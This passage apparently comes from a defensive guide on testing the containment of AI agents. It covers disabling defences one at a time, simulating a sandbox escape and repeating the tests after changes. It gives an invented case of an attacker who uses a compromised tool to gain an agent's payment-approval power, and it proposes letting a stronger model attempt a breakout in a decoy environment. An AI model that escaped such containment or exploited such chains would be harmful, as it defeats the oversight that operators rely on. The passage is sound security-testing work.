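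Switching off one defence at a time tests whether the others are independent. If the tester disables the proxy and the broker then releases the token to an unapproved address, the two were relying on the same check. The tester can also run the script on a spare laptop outside the container, to simulate a successful escape, and record what it can still reach. This test would have shown that the original design had almost no defences left after an escape.

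The tests are worth repeating after any change of model, tool or configuration. The six agencies give an invented example of a company that reviewed a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on it, and an attacker who compromised a minor tool gained the procurement agent's power to approve payments. In the Corelight case, a real system changed without anyone deciding to update it, so the developer should also run the script on a schedule.

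A new model may be able to find attempts that aren't in the script. Rerunning the script won't show this, because the scripted actions don't involve the model and the same container will block the same attempts as before. Before giving a stronger model the same access, the company should have it try to break out of a copy of the environment that holds only fake data, and add anything it finds to the script.
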